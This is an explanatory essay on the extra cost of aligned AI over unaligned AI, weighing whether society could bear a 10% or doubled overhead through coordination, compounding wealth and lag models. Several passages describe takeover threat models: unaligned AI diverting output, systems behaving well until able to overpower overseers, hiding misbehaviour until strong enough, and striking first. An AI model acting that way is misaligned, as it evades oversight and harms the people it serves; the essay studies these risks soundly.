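# How much more can aligned AI cost than unaligned AI? Whether society could bear a 10% or a doubled cost

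## What does it mean for aligned AI to cost more?

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their users or operators want. Developers produce today's systems mostly by training, which means adjusting a very large set of numbers until the outputs score well on some measure. They don't write the system's aims in directly, so it can score well and still end up with aims they did not intend. Work to prevent this takes money, computing power and time. Paul Christiano called this cost an "alignment tax" in *Current work in AI alignment* (2020). How large it can grow before people, firms or states turn to something cheaper depends as much on economics and politics as on engineering.

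### Aligned and unaligned AI

Christiano, who once ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, defines alignment by what a system is trying to do, regardless of its skill. Suppose a human assistant buys apples for her employer because she believes he likes them, but he prefers oranges. She has made a mistake, but she is aligned with him in Christiano's sense because she was trying to do what he wanted. An assistant who knows he prefers oranges but buys apples because the grocer pays her a commission is not aligned.

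*Aligned AI* here means an AI system that tries to do what its user or operator wants, even when nobody is checking. The last condition matters because a system that behaves well only when observed is of little use for work that people cannot observe. *Unaligned AI* means the most productive system available when nobody spends effort on alignment. Such a system may do most of what the user asks while diverting some of its effort to other ends, so it need not be hostile or even noticeably bad at its job.

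The extra cost of aligned AI is how much more it costs than unaligned AI to do the same work. For example, if a company wants ten thousand contracts translated to a given standard, the extra cost is how much more it would pay for aligned AI to do the job than for unaligned AI.

Not everyone defines alignment this way, and the definition affects which costs count. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, identify three ideals of alignment. Some researchers call a system aligned when it reliably does the tasks people give it, others when its use does not worsen harmful trends in society, and others when it does not work toward outcomes that people would reject, including taking control. These ideals can conflict. For example, a project to stop a language model from making things up is alignment work under the first ideal, but a researcher worried about takeover may object that it makes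 the system more competent without improving its aims. Spending on the project would then be an alignment cost under the first ideal and ordinary product development under the third. Christiano's definition is closest to the third.

### Where the extra cost comes from

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, divides the costs into lost performance, development expense and time to deployment. Most of these have a counterpart in ordinary decisions such as hiring a bookkeeper.

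Lost performance means the aligned system does worse at some task than the unaligned one would. For example, a bookkeeper who asks about every unexplained receipt gets through fewer accounts in a day than one who guesses. In AI, Leike gives the example of DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with cautious restrictions that made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes.

Development expense is what the maker pays before the system does any work. For a language model, it covers researchers' time, computing power and the people who rate the model's answers so that training can favor the better ones. Leike's rough guess is that developing InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% of what GPT-3 itself had cost to develop. He adds that most of that expense did not depend on the model's size, so aligning a model ten times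 larger would have taken a similar effort.

Time to deployment is the delay between having a capable system and having one that is aligned well enough to release. OpenAI took about nine months to complete the alignment steps for GPT-3, but by the time Leike wrote, it could do them in three months by reusing data and code. He doubts that this trend can simply continue, because at some point more capable models will need different techniques.

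Another cost comes from safeguards, such as software that monitors the AI's actions, filters on its output and people who review doubtful cases. These add to the cost of every task for as long as the system runs, just as a firm pays an auditor each year however honest its bookkeeper is.

Three of these four can go into a single figure. Let *c* be the cost of one task with unaligned AI. Suppose the aligned system needs a fraction *p* more computing to reach the same quality, the safeguards cost *s* per task, and the developer spreads a development expense *D* over *N* tasks. The extra cost, as a fraction of the unaligned cost, is

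*h* = *p* + (*s* + *D*/*N*)/*c*.

The extra cost of aligned AI, *h*, depends partly on how many tasks the developer sells. In an invented example, a task costs $1 on an unaligned system. The aligned system needs 5% more computing, which adds 5 cents, and monitoring adds another 3 cents. The developer also spends $2 million on alignment work, which comes to 2 cents per task if it sells 100 million tasks, so *h* is 10%. If it sells only 2 million tasks, the alignment work comes to $1 per task and *h* rises to 108%.

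The formula does not capture delay. A developer that releases three months late may have the same cost per task as its rival from then on, but it has lost three months of sales and perhaps its leading position. It is better to report that loss separately, as a lag, than to convert it to a percentage.

### Overhead and efficiency

The *overhead*, *h*, is the extra cost of getting the same work from aligned AI, as a fraction of the cost with unaligned AI. Some arguments instead use *efficiency*, which is the cost of the cheapest system that can do a task divided by the cost of the system in question. When the unaligned system is the cheapest, the aligned system's efficiency is 1/(1 + *h*), which is also the fraction of the unaligned system's work that the aligned system can do on the same budget.

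| Overhead *h* | Cost compared with unaligned AI | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 91% |
| 11% | 1.11 times | 90% |
| 50% | 1.5 times | 67% |
| 100% | 2 times | 50% |
| 900% | 10 times | 10% |

The percentage loss in efficiency and the percentage increase in cost are nearly equal when the gap is small, but they differ much more when it is large. A system that is 10% less efficient costs about 11% more, but one that is 50% less efficient costs twice as much. A system that costs 50% more is only about 33% less efficient. The phrase "a 100% alignment tax" is even more confusing. Leike uses it to mean twice the computing, but some other writers count the tax as the share of performance lost, so for them 100% means that nobody can build a useful aligned system.

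Leike's measure is close to the overhead as defined here, though it covers only computing. If the aligned model needs T% more computing at the time of use to recover the performance it lost, the tax is T%. A model that has to write two answers every time and submit the better one, a method known as best-of-2, therefore has a 100% tax. Leike also considers a model that needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, and puts the tax at 40%. His definition gives 30%, because the unaligned model would also have made one of those four attempts, so the aligned model uses 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times as much computing.

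### The missing baseline and the level of assurance

Measuring an overhead requires an unaligned system to compare with, and developers rarely build the right one and hardly ever sell it.

The obvious baseline for comparison is the raw model, straight from its first round of training on a mass of text. It predicts how a text will continue and hasn't been trained to help users, so it is awkward to use. Leike reports that people who compared answers to typical customer requests preferred, on average, a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 had worked examples to imitate. By this comparison the overhead of alignment is well below zero, since the preferred model was less than a hundredth of the size. *The case for a negative alignment tax* considers whether alignment work could make systems more capable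 in general.

To judge what people would be tempted to use, aligned AI should be compared with the most productive system that a developer with no interest in alignment could make, rather than with the raw model. Such a developer would still train its model to be useful, since usefulness sells. It would skip only the work that customers do not notice or would rather do without, such as certain refusals, tests for hidden aims, and monitoring. Leike makes a related reservation, noting that the preference for InstructGPT does not account for content restrictions, which may carry a cost of their own. The cost of the baseline system usually has to be estimated. Researchers can measure what a particular training step or monitor costs by comparing one model with and without it, but adding such figures up to a total is guesswork. For future systems, Christiano has usually picked a specific training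 method that looks powerful and possibly unsafe, and asked how far a safe variant would fall short of it. This at least makes the baseline explicit.

The other difficulty is that alignment comes in degrees. Making a model polite and helpful in ordinary conversation may cost little. Establishing good grounds to believe that the same model would behave well with unsupervised access to a company's bank accounts would probably cost much more. A figure for the extra cost of alignment therefore means little without a stated level of assurance. Otherwise, a developer could claim zero extra cost by doing nothing and calling the model aligned.

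The extra cost of aligned AI depends on how likely the alignment has to be to succeed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, argued that aligning such a system takes extra code and testing and rules out some of the fastest routes. *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (Yudkowsky, 2017) put up for debate the claim that a careful project would need at least 50% more time than one that cut every corner, or two more years if that was less. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a human's.) "Careful" meant having a better than 25% chance of success. That is far below the safety people expect of an aircraft, and a project that aimed at 99% would presumably need much longer. Yudkowsky compared this with some of NASA's code, which is almost free of bugs but costs a hundred times the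 usual amount per line.

Nobody can yet measure the level of assurance with confidence either. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, treats measuring alignment as a research problem in its own right. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* lists several open tasks, including tests for behaviour that people cannot efficiently oversee and tests that still work on a model that might try to deceive the tester. So any estimate of how much assurance a given amount of money buys is uncertain about both the money and the assurance, and probably more so about the assurance.

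### The phrase "alignment tax"

The idea of an alignment tax goes back to Yudkowsky, and Christiano popularized it. The earliest use quoted in Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* is from Christiano's 2019 talk at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement. In the talk, he credited the idea to Yudkowsky and described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

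In the talk, Christiano divides the problem of making AI go well into making it competent, making it aligned and coping with its effects on the world. The tax is part of the second problem. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised the talk for the Alignment Newsletter, sets out two responses to it. One is to pay the tax, either by persuading the important actors that alignment is worth the money or by drawing up agreements that make it easier for them all to bear the cost together. He gives the OpenAI Charter, the company's published statement of principles, as an example of such an agreement. The other is to reduce the tax through technical research, either by making methods that are already easy to align more capable or by finding ways to align the methods that developers actually use. Christiano's own work takes the latter approach. The two responses complement each other because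 reducing the tax leaves less for the actors to pay.

Later writers narrowed the meaning of "alignment tax". Engineers came to use it mainly for the drop in a model's test scores after alignment training, and Wiktionary now defines it as a loss of AI capabilities. These uses leave out development expense, delay and monitoring, so a finding of "no alignment tax" in a machine learning paper can be correct even though it excludes most of the added cost.

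### Tolerable for whom?

Whether a given overhead is tolerable depends on who has to tolerate it, and there are at least three different tests.

A user tolerates the overhead if they still choose aligned AI at the higher price. Their choice depends on what they get for the money and how easily they can switch. Leike thinks even a 10% overhead might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who rent a model over the internet can easily move to another supplier. But he thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold cost could be acceptable for AI that does alignment research, since it doesn't have to compete on price. If such research would cost 1% of a new system's development budget without the overhead, a 1,000% overhead would raise that to only 11%.

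A developer can bear the extra cost of alignment if it can stay in business. A firm that spends $80 to earn $100 would still make a profit if a 10% overhead raised its costs to $88. If its costs doubled to $160, it would fail unless it could charge at least 60% more or find investors willing to cover the loss. A law that binds all its competitors equally could make the higher price possible, even if no single customer would have paid it voluntarily.

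The last test is whether society keeps control of its future. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* treats the problem as solved if people avoid a takeover by badly behaved AI and can still get a significant portion of the benefits that very capable AI offers. Since they don't need all of those benefits, there is room for some overhead. How much depends on which advantages determine who gains control. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* distinguishes competing on performance, cost and date of arrival, and separates competition for popularity in the economy from competition for control of the future. In one of its scenarios, the market rewards all three kinds of advantage, while control goes mostly to the systems that perform best. Aligned AI could then lose a large part of the market on price without society losing control. Conversely, customers might willingly pay double while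 a few actors who refuse to pay gain enough of an advantage to decide matters for everyone. Christiano's contrast between a 10% gap, which society could probably absorb, and a tenfold one, which it probably could not, is mainly about whether society keeps control.

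## Why might society absorb a 10% gap but not a tenfold one?

Christiano drew this contrast in *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an essay on the website Arbital that he wrote in about 2015 for his AI control blog. He offers no data for either half of the contrast, but starts from a simple model to argue that a larger gap should be harder to absorb.

### Efficiency and the retained share

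In the model, a system's output is proportional to its efficiency, and the output splits between the user and whatever other ends the system pursues. Christiano calls the fraction that the user keeps the system's safety. A more specific name is the *retained share*. The user then gets

return = budget × efficiency × retained share.

Suppose $100 spent on unaligned AI buys 100 units of work, of which the user keeps 80 and the system diverts 20. If an aligned system costs 11% more, the same $100 buys 90 units, and the user keeps them all. If it costs twice as much, $100 buys only 50 units, so a user who considered only the return would choose the unaligned system.

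The retained share is an average, so a system with a one in five chance of taking everything has the same retained share, 80%, as one that always diverts a fifth. Many people who write about advanced AI expect systems of the first kind, which either serve their user fully or take everything. Christiano reasoned similarly about the whole world in a 2018 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. He guessed that if 10% of powerful AI systems were aligned, humanity would get roughly 10% of the value it would get if they all were. If that guess is wrong and a single powerful unaligned system could ruin everything, a society that kept 95% of its investment in aligned AI would have gained very little.

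Some users might choose unaligned AI even if it left them with less, because they share its goals, value the spread of intelligence for its own sake, or accept a subsidy from someone who does. The work that the AI diverts to its own goals can also fund more unaligned AI. If unaligned AI is much more productive, resources invested in it grow faster than everyone else's, and the original human population's share of influence shrinks. Christiano estimated that a tenfold advantage could multiply the relative influence of unsafe investments at least thirtyfold in a decade.

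Ordinary law and management might be able to contain unaligned AI, since society already copes with employees who put themselves first. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, Christiano thought the comparison with a bad employee was fairly good, but he imagined ten such employees for every human. He said social arrangements might still thwart them, but society would have put itself in a really bad position.

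### Why a wider gap is harder to manage

If aligned AI were as efficient as any other AI, people would have no economic reason to use anything else, so it would hardly matter how badly society coordinated. Coordination here means any arrangement, from professional norms to treaties, that leads people to bear a cost they would avoid if acting alone. If coordination were perfect, aligned AI could cost a thousand times as much and still be the only kind in use. Between these extremes, Christiano argues, good engineering can make up for weak coordination and vice versa.

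A larger gap worsens almost everything that makes coordination hard. It increases the temptation to switch secretly to unaligned AI, which cuts a firm's costs by 9% if aligned AI costs 10% more, by half if it costs twice as much, and by 90% if it costs ten times as much. It leaves less time to coordinate, because the resources of those who switch grow faster. Society also needs better compliance, because a small amount of unsafe investment that would stay small under a 10% gap could become a major global influence under a tenfold one.

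In *Confused about AI research as a means of addressing AI risk* (2019), Eli Rose raised the worry that a company that makes very safe cars achieves nothing if nobody buys them. Christiano replied that consumers care somewhat about safety, that legislators may regulate if the harm falls mostly on other people, and that the number of developers is limited. If the costs were low and the moral case clear, the leading developers might all accept them. But people can choose a safe car only if someone knows how to build one.

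His essay describes how fairly mild pressure could close a small gap. Engineers tend to prefer projects they think contribute to human welfare, so hiring for an unsafe project would be a little harder. Safe systems would then improve slightly faster and become easier for customers to use. Regulation would only need to make unsafe projects slightly harder. It might not have to be international, because the most efficient jurisdictions could act alone.

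Suppose the country with the cheapest power and the best supply of chips and engineers bans unaligned AI, and running AI anywhere else costs 15% more. A developer would lose money by moving abroad to avoid a 10% overhead for aligned AI, but would save a good deal by moving to avoid a 100% overhead.

Each kind of pressure has to grow with the overhead. The figures below are invented, and in each row a single measure has to offset the whole overhead. In this example, wages make up half the cost of an unaligned project, and inspectors catch one violation in twenty.

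| Measure | 10% overhead | 100% overhead | 900% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra pay engineers demand to work on unaligned AI | 20% | 200% | 1,800% |
| Extra cost of operating where the law is lax | 10% | 100% | 900% |
| Fine per violation, as a multiple of the yearly cost of unaligned AI | 2 | 20 | 180 |

A doubled cost needs ten times as much pressure as a 10% overhead. Some of the figures in the middle column are still imaginable. For example, moving abroad might double a developer's costs if one country and its allies controlled nearly all the advanced chips. But few engineers could insist on triple pay, and their preferences would count for less if AI did most of the engineering. A fine of 20 times a firm's annual AI bill might bankrupt it, and raising the fine beyond that point would add no deterrence. The measures can work together, and more frequent inspections would allow smaller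 fines, but a doubling would still require much more than a slight nudge.

If the gap were very large, states would have to restrict unaligned AI everywhere, or confiscate the resources of unaligned systems and the people who side with them. Christiano would be surprised if international politics could block AI that was many times more efficient than aligned AI, and he compares the task to nuclear disarmament. He is less sure whether informal coordination among researchers could handle a large gap, and says he could see it going either way.

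### What this implies for research, and for a doubled cost

Christiano advises researchers to aim for high efficiency in safe systems. He argues that raising it from 10% to 90% is worth more than raising it from 1% to 10%, because society would probably fail at both 1% and 10%. Researchers needn't reach 100%, since 90% may be close enough for social measures to make up the remaining gap.

Some invented probabilities show how the argument works. Suppose the chance that society copes is as follows.

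| Efficiency of aligned AI | Cost compared with unaligned AI | Invented chance that society copes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 times | 2% |
| 10% | 10 times | 10% |
| 50% | 2 times | 45% |
| 90% | 1.11 times | 80% |
| 100% | the same | 100% |

In the table, going from 1% to 10% efficiency adds 8 percentage points to the chance that society copes, and going from 10% to 90% adds 70. This supports Christiano's advice to aim high more than his view that 90% is enough. Going from 90% to full efficiency adds another 20 points, so leaving society to cope with the remaining gap makes sense only if the gap is hard to close or if the chance of coping at 90% is higher than the table shows.

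The 45% chance for a doubled cost is the least certain figure. Christiano does not say where a doubling falls, and other writers don't seem to have addressed the question. Even if his estimates for 90% and 10% efficiency were exactly right, the figure for a doubling would depend on how one interpolates between them. A doubling means 50% efficiency, which is midway between the two, so a straight line gives 45%. Measured by cost, a doubling is only a tenth of the way from 1.11 times to 10 times, and a straight line gives 73%. Equal percentage steps in cost give 61%. The chance may also not fall smoothly. If society can manage only mild pressure, the chance could collapse somewhere between a 10% and a 100% overhead, and would then be about as low for a doubling as for a tenfold gap. This matters to researchers because it determines whether most of the benefit comes from reducing a tenfold cost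 to a doubling or from reducing a doubling to a 10% overhead.

The closest thing to an estimate comes from a December 2022 discussion between Christiano and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, the AI safety company that published it. Christiano predicted that 5–50% of total investment would go to alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked. If the rest of the budget stays the same, putting half of the total into alignment doubles the cost of development, while putting in 5% raises it by about 5%. Alfour expected only 1–5%, and he doubted that the money would buy much useful research, partly because funders find it hard to tell good alignment work from bad.

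These are predictions of what developers will spend, which is different from what society can bear. But if a developer willingly spent half its budget on alignment, that would be some evidence that a doubled development cost was bearable, at least when the danger looked severe. Christiano also expected delay to be limited to three to six months if the risks were significant but rather subtle, and to one to two years in a typical case that was heading for disaster. He thought a longer delay would be hard for institutional, political and social reasons.

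The two men disagreed most about what evidence would persuade people to pay. Christiano expected alarming demonstrations. For example, safety testers might find that an AI takeover had a real chance of success, or laboratory systems might behave well until they could overpower their overseer, and then do so. Alfour doubted that laboratory results would convince anyone, and he expected a system in the real world not to misbehave openly until it thought it had enough power to win. If Alfour is right, society might never see a reason to pay a doubled cost, even if it could afford to.

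Hubinger (2020) took up the demand for efficiency in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, which judges each proposal on four criteria. Two of them concern competitiveness: whether developers can afford to train the system, and whether the trained system performs as well as the alternatives. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Christiano gave a practical reason to work on the technical side. He thought that how people behave accounts for more of the uncertainty about the outcome than how much technical research they do in advance, but that increasing the research by 10% would be easy, while a comparable change in behavior would be a huge project.

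### How much coordination can society manage?

In the same interview, Christiano said that competition is in some sense the only reason there is a problem. If property were completely secure, cautious people could ignore the race, live on what they owned and develop AI slowly. But most resources, especially in space, belong to nobody yet, and a country ten years ahead in technology would end up with more of them even without a war. Still, he guessed that perhaps a third of the problem would remain without any competition, because people want nicer things next year and would rush to use AI anyway.

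Rivals who agree to slow down have to check on each other, because Christiano was pessimistic that any serious agreement could rely on trust alone. A firm would struggle to prove that it meets a safety standard without revealing enough for a competitor to copy its research. Showing its code doesn't prove much, because a hidden team could be writing the real program. Firms could accept monitors and whistleblowers whom the other side trusts, or they could share all their research and agree on how to compensate the leader for its lost advantage. Sharing is easiest when each side believes it is behind and hardest when each believes it is ahead.

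A small gap makes these difficulties easier to manage. Inspectors who miss most violations may still deter a firm that would save only 9% by cheating, but not one that would save 90%. Even a 10% gap may cause trouble, though. In another essay, *Directions and desiderata for AI control*, which a reader quoted in reply to Rose, Christiano warns that nobody can safely adopt an uncompetitive alignment method alone. The most efficient systems will then come from whoever accepts the greatest risk of catastrophe, and a country that handicaps its own AI industry may fall behind a less careful one. Avoiding this requires global coordination.

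This is consistent with the claim that a few efficient jurisdictions could handle a modest gap, provided those jurisdictions are far enough ahead, or have low enough costs, to carry the handicap. Christiano told Rose much the same in 2019, saying that if the leaders in the field invest in safety, society might survive a degree of uncompetitiveness in line with the size of their lead. So a 10% gap between two evenly matched rivals could be more dangerous than a 50% gap for a secure leader. Christiano still expected society to lose some efficiency, and wanted researchers to keep the loss as small as possible because each increase makes the coordination problem harder.

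Coordination is also only one of several ways to avoid disaster. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, from August 2019, Christiano listed several. Alignment may not be a real problem, ordinary effort may solve it, or researchers may solve it on paper in advance. If all that fails, people may decline to build systems that would destroy what they value. He also thought unaligned AI is probably not that bad. Partly for these reasons, he put the expected loss from failing to align AI at about 10% of the future's value, a figure he described as made up.

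Christiano pointed out that these chances are correlated. An incompetent society is more likely to fail at both the engineering and the coordination. This is a problem for the table of probabilities above, which is implicitly about how a typical society would cope with each gap. A society that ends up with a large gap because it neglected alignment research is probably worse than typical at everything else as well. On the other hand, a little success in each area may be enough even if a little success in only one would not be. A clear understanding of the danger would help in each area, because it guides the engineers and gives everyone else a reason to hold back.

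### When a leader could afford a large gap

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has been less concerned with competitiveness. According to AI Impacts, MIRI was more willing than Christiano to settle for an AI with very narrow capabilities. Its researchers talked about a system that could copy a strawberry without badly disturbing anything else. To help, such a system would have to do some particular job that protects the world from other AI. If it could, it wouldn't need to compete for customers, and its cost on every other task would hardly matter.

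Much of the disagreement is about how large the gap is likely to be. MIRI thought that systems built like today's were probably impossible to align, so an aligned version at 90% efficiency would never exist. Christiano thought it somewhat more likely than not that researchers could build one. They also defined success differently. MIRI wanted a guarantee that nobody would ever create unaligned AI, whereas Christiano wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in when they built them. Someone who needs that guarantee can't accept a society in which a little unaligned AI is always in use, even if the overhead of aligned AI is only 10%.

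The argument would also change if takeoff, the period in which AI goes from having modest effects to being far more capable than people, were very sudden. In a postscript to the Arbital essay, Christiano considers a takeoff lasting days or weeks, in which the first developer might take over the world before anyone caught up. If that developer's aligned system were a tenth as efficient, the takeover might take ten weeks instead of one, which would matter only if a rival were close behind. Researchers who expect such a takeoff should be more interested in raising aligned AI from 0.001% to 10% of unaligned AI's efficiency, since 10% may be all they need.

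Christiano told 80,000 Hours that he saw about a one in four chance of some developer gaining a decisive strategic advantage, where others might say two in three. He expected human-level AI to arrive in a world already full of systems almost as good. The leading developer would then have only a small lead and couldn't be picky about which tasks to give its AI, so aligned AI would have to compete at whatever people wanted done. He admitted that the best argument against his view was speed, since even this gradual takeoff might take only a couple of years. If three months of AI progress were equivalent to doubling the size of an animal's brain, a developer that kept its work secret for nine months might gain a huge lead.

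To see how much this exception helps, suppose, again with invented numbers, that society has a 10% chance of coping with a tenfold gap if takeoff is gradual, and a 50% chance if it is sudden, because half the time the leader is careful and well ahead. If the chance of a decisive advantage is one in four, as Christiano estimated, the overall chance of coping is 20%. If it is two in three, the overall chance is 37%. That is a considerable improvement, but the 50% may be too high. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, also from August 2019, Shah put the chance of doom at perhaps 70% or more if AI went from below human level to vastly superhuman within a week. He held the figure loosely, and his reason was that people would lose the opportunity to notice and correct mistakes. Even a leader with no competitors, who could bear the overhead, might therefore get the alignment wrong.

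### Would fear of extinction make developers pay?

Shah was otherwise fairly optimistic. His extremely rough guess was a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without further effort from people mainly concerned with the long-term future. His main reason was that takeoff would probably be gradual and researchers would fix problems properly as they appeared. He noted, for example, that researchers did a lot of work on fairness once people noticed that AI systems could be unfair.

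Shah also expected developers to be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. Each side in a nuclear standoff gains something from being able to destroy the other, but a developer gains nothing from AI that destroys everyone. Even if the United States and China each believed that the first to build general AI would win the universe, he thought they would still take significantly less risk, since extinction is worse than losing.

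Most of the harm is an externality, meaning it falls on people other than those who decide. Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, makes the general point that safety is expensive and a common good, so nobody has a proper incentive to invest enough in it. Suppose an overhead of $10 billion would remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction. If each life is worth $1 million, the world's eight billion people should pay up to $800 billion for that. A country of 340 million, looking only after its own, should pay up to $34 billion, which still covers the overhead. A firm with 5,000 employees who each value their own life at $100 million would pay only $50 million. This invented example leaves out future generations, who have no say in the decision and whose lives would raise the amount the world should pay.

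Shah's argument is much stronger when the risk is larger. If the same overhead removed a 10% chance of extinction, those 5,000 employees should be willing to pay up to $50 billion just to protect their own lives. So self-interest could lead a firm to accept even a large overhead if its staff believed the danger was that great. Self-interest would do little about a 1 in 10,000 risk, which is enormous for the world but small for each employee.

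Fear of extinction also offers little protection against the gradual loss in Christiano's model, where unaligned AI diverts a fraction of its output and compounds it, because a developer could live comfortably through decades of that loss. Shah said in the interview that he kept forgetting to account for a future in which AI systems slowly take over the economy and humans lose control, though it still seemed totally possible to him.

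## How far behind does the overhead put those who pay it?

Anyone who pays the overhead falls behind someone who doesn't, and the gap can be measured as share of wealth or as lag. Share of wealth tracks how quickly the resources invested in unaligned AI outgrow everyone else's, so it suits questions about decades of economic growth. Lag is the time by which a developer that pays the overhead trails one that doesn't, and it matters most in a race between a few companies or countries.

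### Share of wealth

Suppose people invest some capital in aligned AI and some in unaligned AI, and reinvest all the returns. If the unsafe capital earns *k* times the return, it doubles *k* times while the safe capital doubles once. After *n* doublings of the safe capital, the ratio of unsafe to safe capital has therefore grown by a factor of

2^(*kn*) / 2^*n* = 2^((*k* − 1)*n*).

If aligned AI costs 1 + *h* times as much for the same work, the simplest assumption is that *k* = 1 + *h*, and the factor becomes 2^(*hn*). With a 10% overhead, the ratio doubles after the safe capital has doubled ten times, or grown about a thousandfold. With a doubled cost, the ratio doubles every time the safe capital does. With a tenfold cost, the ratio grows by a factor of 512 each time the safe capital doubles.

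Christiano's estimate that a tenfold advantage multiplies relative influence by thirty per decade starts from average economic growth. His Arbital essay puts the gain at up to 1,000 times, starting from the return on capital instead. He doesn't show the calculation, but growth rates of 4% and 10% reproduce both figures. Ten times those rates is 40% and 100% a year, which would multiply an investment by 29 and 1,024 in a decade.

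Those figures don't account for everyone else's growth. Over the same decade, safe investments would grow by a factor of 1.5 at 4% and 2.6 at 10%, so the relative gains are about 20 and 395. The formula above assumes continuous reinvestment, which gives 34 and about 5,300 instead. Christiano's range is therefore right only to within an order of magnitude, but even at the lowest of these figures, a negligible holding would become a large one within a generation.

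The next table assumes that 1% of the world's capital is initially in unaligned AI. It compares an economy where safe capital grows by 4% a year with one where it doubles every year, as it might if AI could do nearly all work.

| Overhead | Unsafe share after 10 years at 4% growth | Time to reach half at 4% growth | Unsafe share after 10 years, doubling yearly | Time to reach half, doubling yearly |
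|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.04% | 1,170 years | 2% | 66 years |
| 50% | 1.2% | 234 years | 24% | 13 years |
| 100% | 1.5% | 117 years | 91% | 6.6 years |
| 900% | 26% | 13 years | over 99.9% | 9 months |

At ordinary growth rates, a society facing a doubled cost has several generations to notice the problem and respond, but in the fast economy it has less than seven years. With a 10% overhead, it has decades in both cases.

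If nobody ever responds, the outcome depends on how many times wealth doubles in total, not on how fast. Growth must stop somewhere. If wealth rises in line with energy use, for example, it would double about 44 more times by the time we captured all of the Sun's output. Over that much growth, a 10% overhead would raise the unsafe share from 1% to about 18%, which is a modest part of the future to lose. A doubled cost would raise it to nearly 100%, though slowly at first.

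### What the compounding model leaves out

The assumption that *k* = 1 + *h* may understate the disadvantage of using aligned AI. Suppose a firm spends $100 a year on aligned AI and sells the results for $110, a 10% return. If the overhead is 10%, $100 of unaligned AI does 10% more work, which sells for $121. That is a 21% return, so *k* is 2.1 rather than 1.1, and the 10% overhead has about the same effect as a doubled cost in the table. If aligned AI costs twice as much, $100 of unaligned AI brings in $220 and *k* is 12. Returns that high would attract imitators and drive prices down, but then the firm that pays the overhead would make a loss. In a business with thin margins, even a small overhead could therefore shift capital quickly to firms that use unaligned AI.

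Other simplifications make the model too pessimistic. Businesses pay for more than AI, so if AI makes up a fifth of their costs, doubling its price raises the total by 20%, although that protection disappears as AI takes over more of the work. People also own land and other assets whose value may rise when unaligned AI makes the economy richer, and governments can tax the fastest-growing fortunes.

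The AI does not own all the unsafe capital either. Suppose users keep 80% of the returns, and the AI diverts the other 20% and reinvests it for its own ends. The users' holdings then grow at 80% of the rate of the unsafe pool. After the pool has doubled five times, the users own half of it and the AI controls the other half. If aligned AI costs twice as much, safe capital doubles only two and a half times in that period. Both before and after that point, the users' wealth grows 1.6 times as fast as that of people who chose aligned AI, so they have no selfish reason to stop. With a 10% overhead, it would grow only 0.88 times as fast, and a selfish user would choose aligned AI.

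The model also treats aligned and unaligned AI as differing only in cost. Christiano examined that idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), which takes its name from an argument in game theory. In some games an extra move can never hurt, so the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any move and then use that strategy. The corresponding assumption about AI is that people with aligned AI can gain influence over the long-run future as effectively as unaligned AI with the same resources. If it holds, people who start with 99% of the world's resources should end up with about 99% of the influence.

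An overhead breaks this assumption because people must spend more to copy the unaligned AI's strategy, and the formula measures the resulting loss. The assumption can also fail without an overhead. People need food, clean air and physical safety, and an AI system may need none of these. An unaligned system might also persuade people to give up what they want, or cooperate with other AI systems better than people cooperate with each other.

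The assumption can also fail because of war. Suppose people and an unaligned AI each control half of everything, and whichever side strikes first has a 60% chance of taking it all and a 40% chance of ruining both. An AI that wants as many resources as possible would strike, because it expects an average of 60% from striking and 50% from peace. People who would be almost as happy with half of everything as with all of it could copy this strategy, but they would expect to be worse off than under peace. The game-theory argument applies only when one side's loss is the other's gain, and here both can lose.

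Alignment itself may rule out some strategies. If an aligned system does only what its user understands and approves of, it can't use a plan too subtle for the user to follow. A system that acts on its own view of the user's long-term interests could use such a plan, but the user would have less control over the system. A comparison of prices would leave out either disadvantage, so society could lose influence faster than the formula implies.

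### Lag

For a developer in a race, the more natural question is how many months the overhead costs. Let *D* be the time in which the cost of a given capability halves. If an unaligned system costs $100 million to build now, an equally capable one will cost $50 million after a time *D* and $25 million after 2*D*. The aligned version costs 1 + *h* times as much at every date. A developer with the same budget therefore has to wait until the cost has fallen by a factor of 1 + *h*, which gives

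lag = *D* × log₂(1 + *h*).

If *D* is six months, a 10% overhead causes a lag of about 25 days, a doubled cost six months, and a tenfold cost 20 months.

Large overheads look much less bad when measured by lag than by share of wealth. Raising the cost from double to tenfold multiplies the lag by only 3.3. A developer two years ahead of everyone else could therefore pay a tenfold cost and still finish first, even though an economy with the same overhead would soon lose most of its wealth to unaligned AI. The formula assumes equal budgets, so a richer developer can avoid some of the lag by spending more.

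### How fast is the cost falling?

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives a historical estimate of *D*. It used over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This covers only better methods. If the price of computing also halves every two years, the cost of a given capability halves every six months, because the two rates add (1/8 + 1/24 = 1/6).

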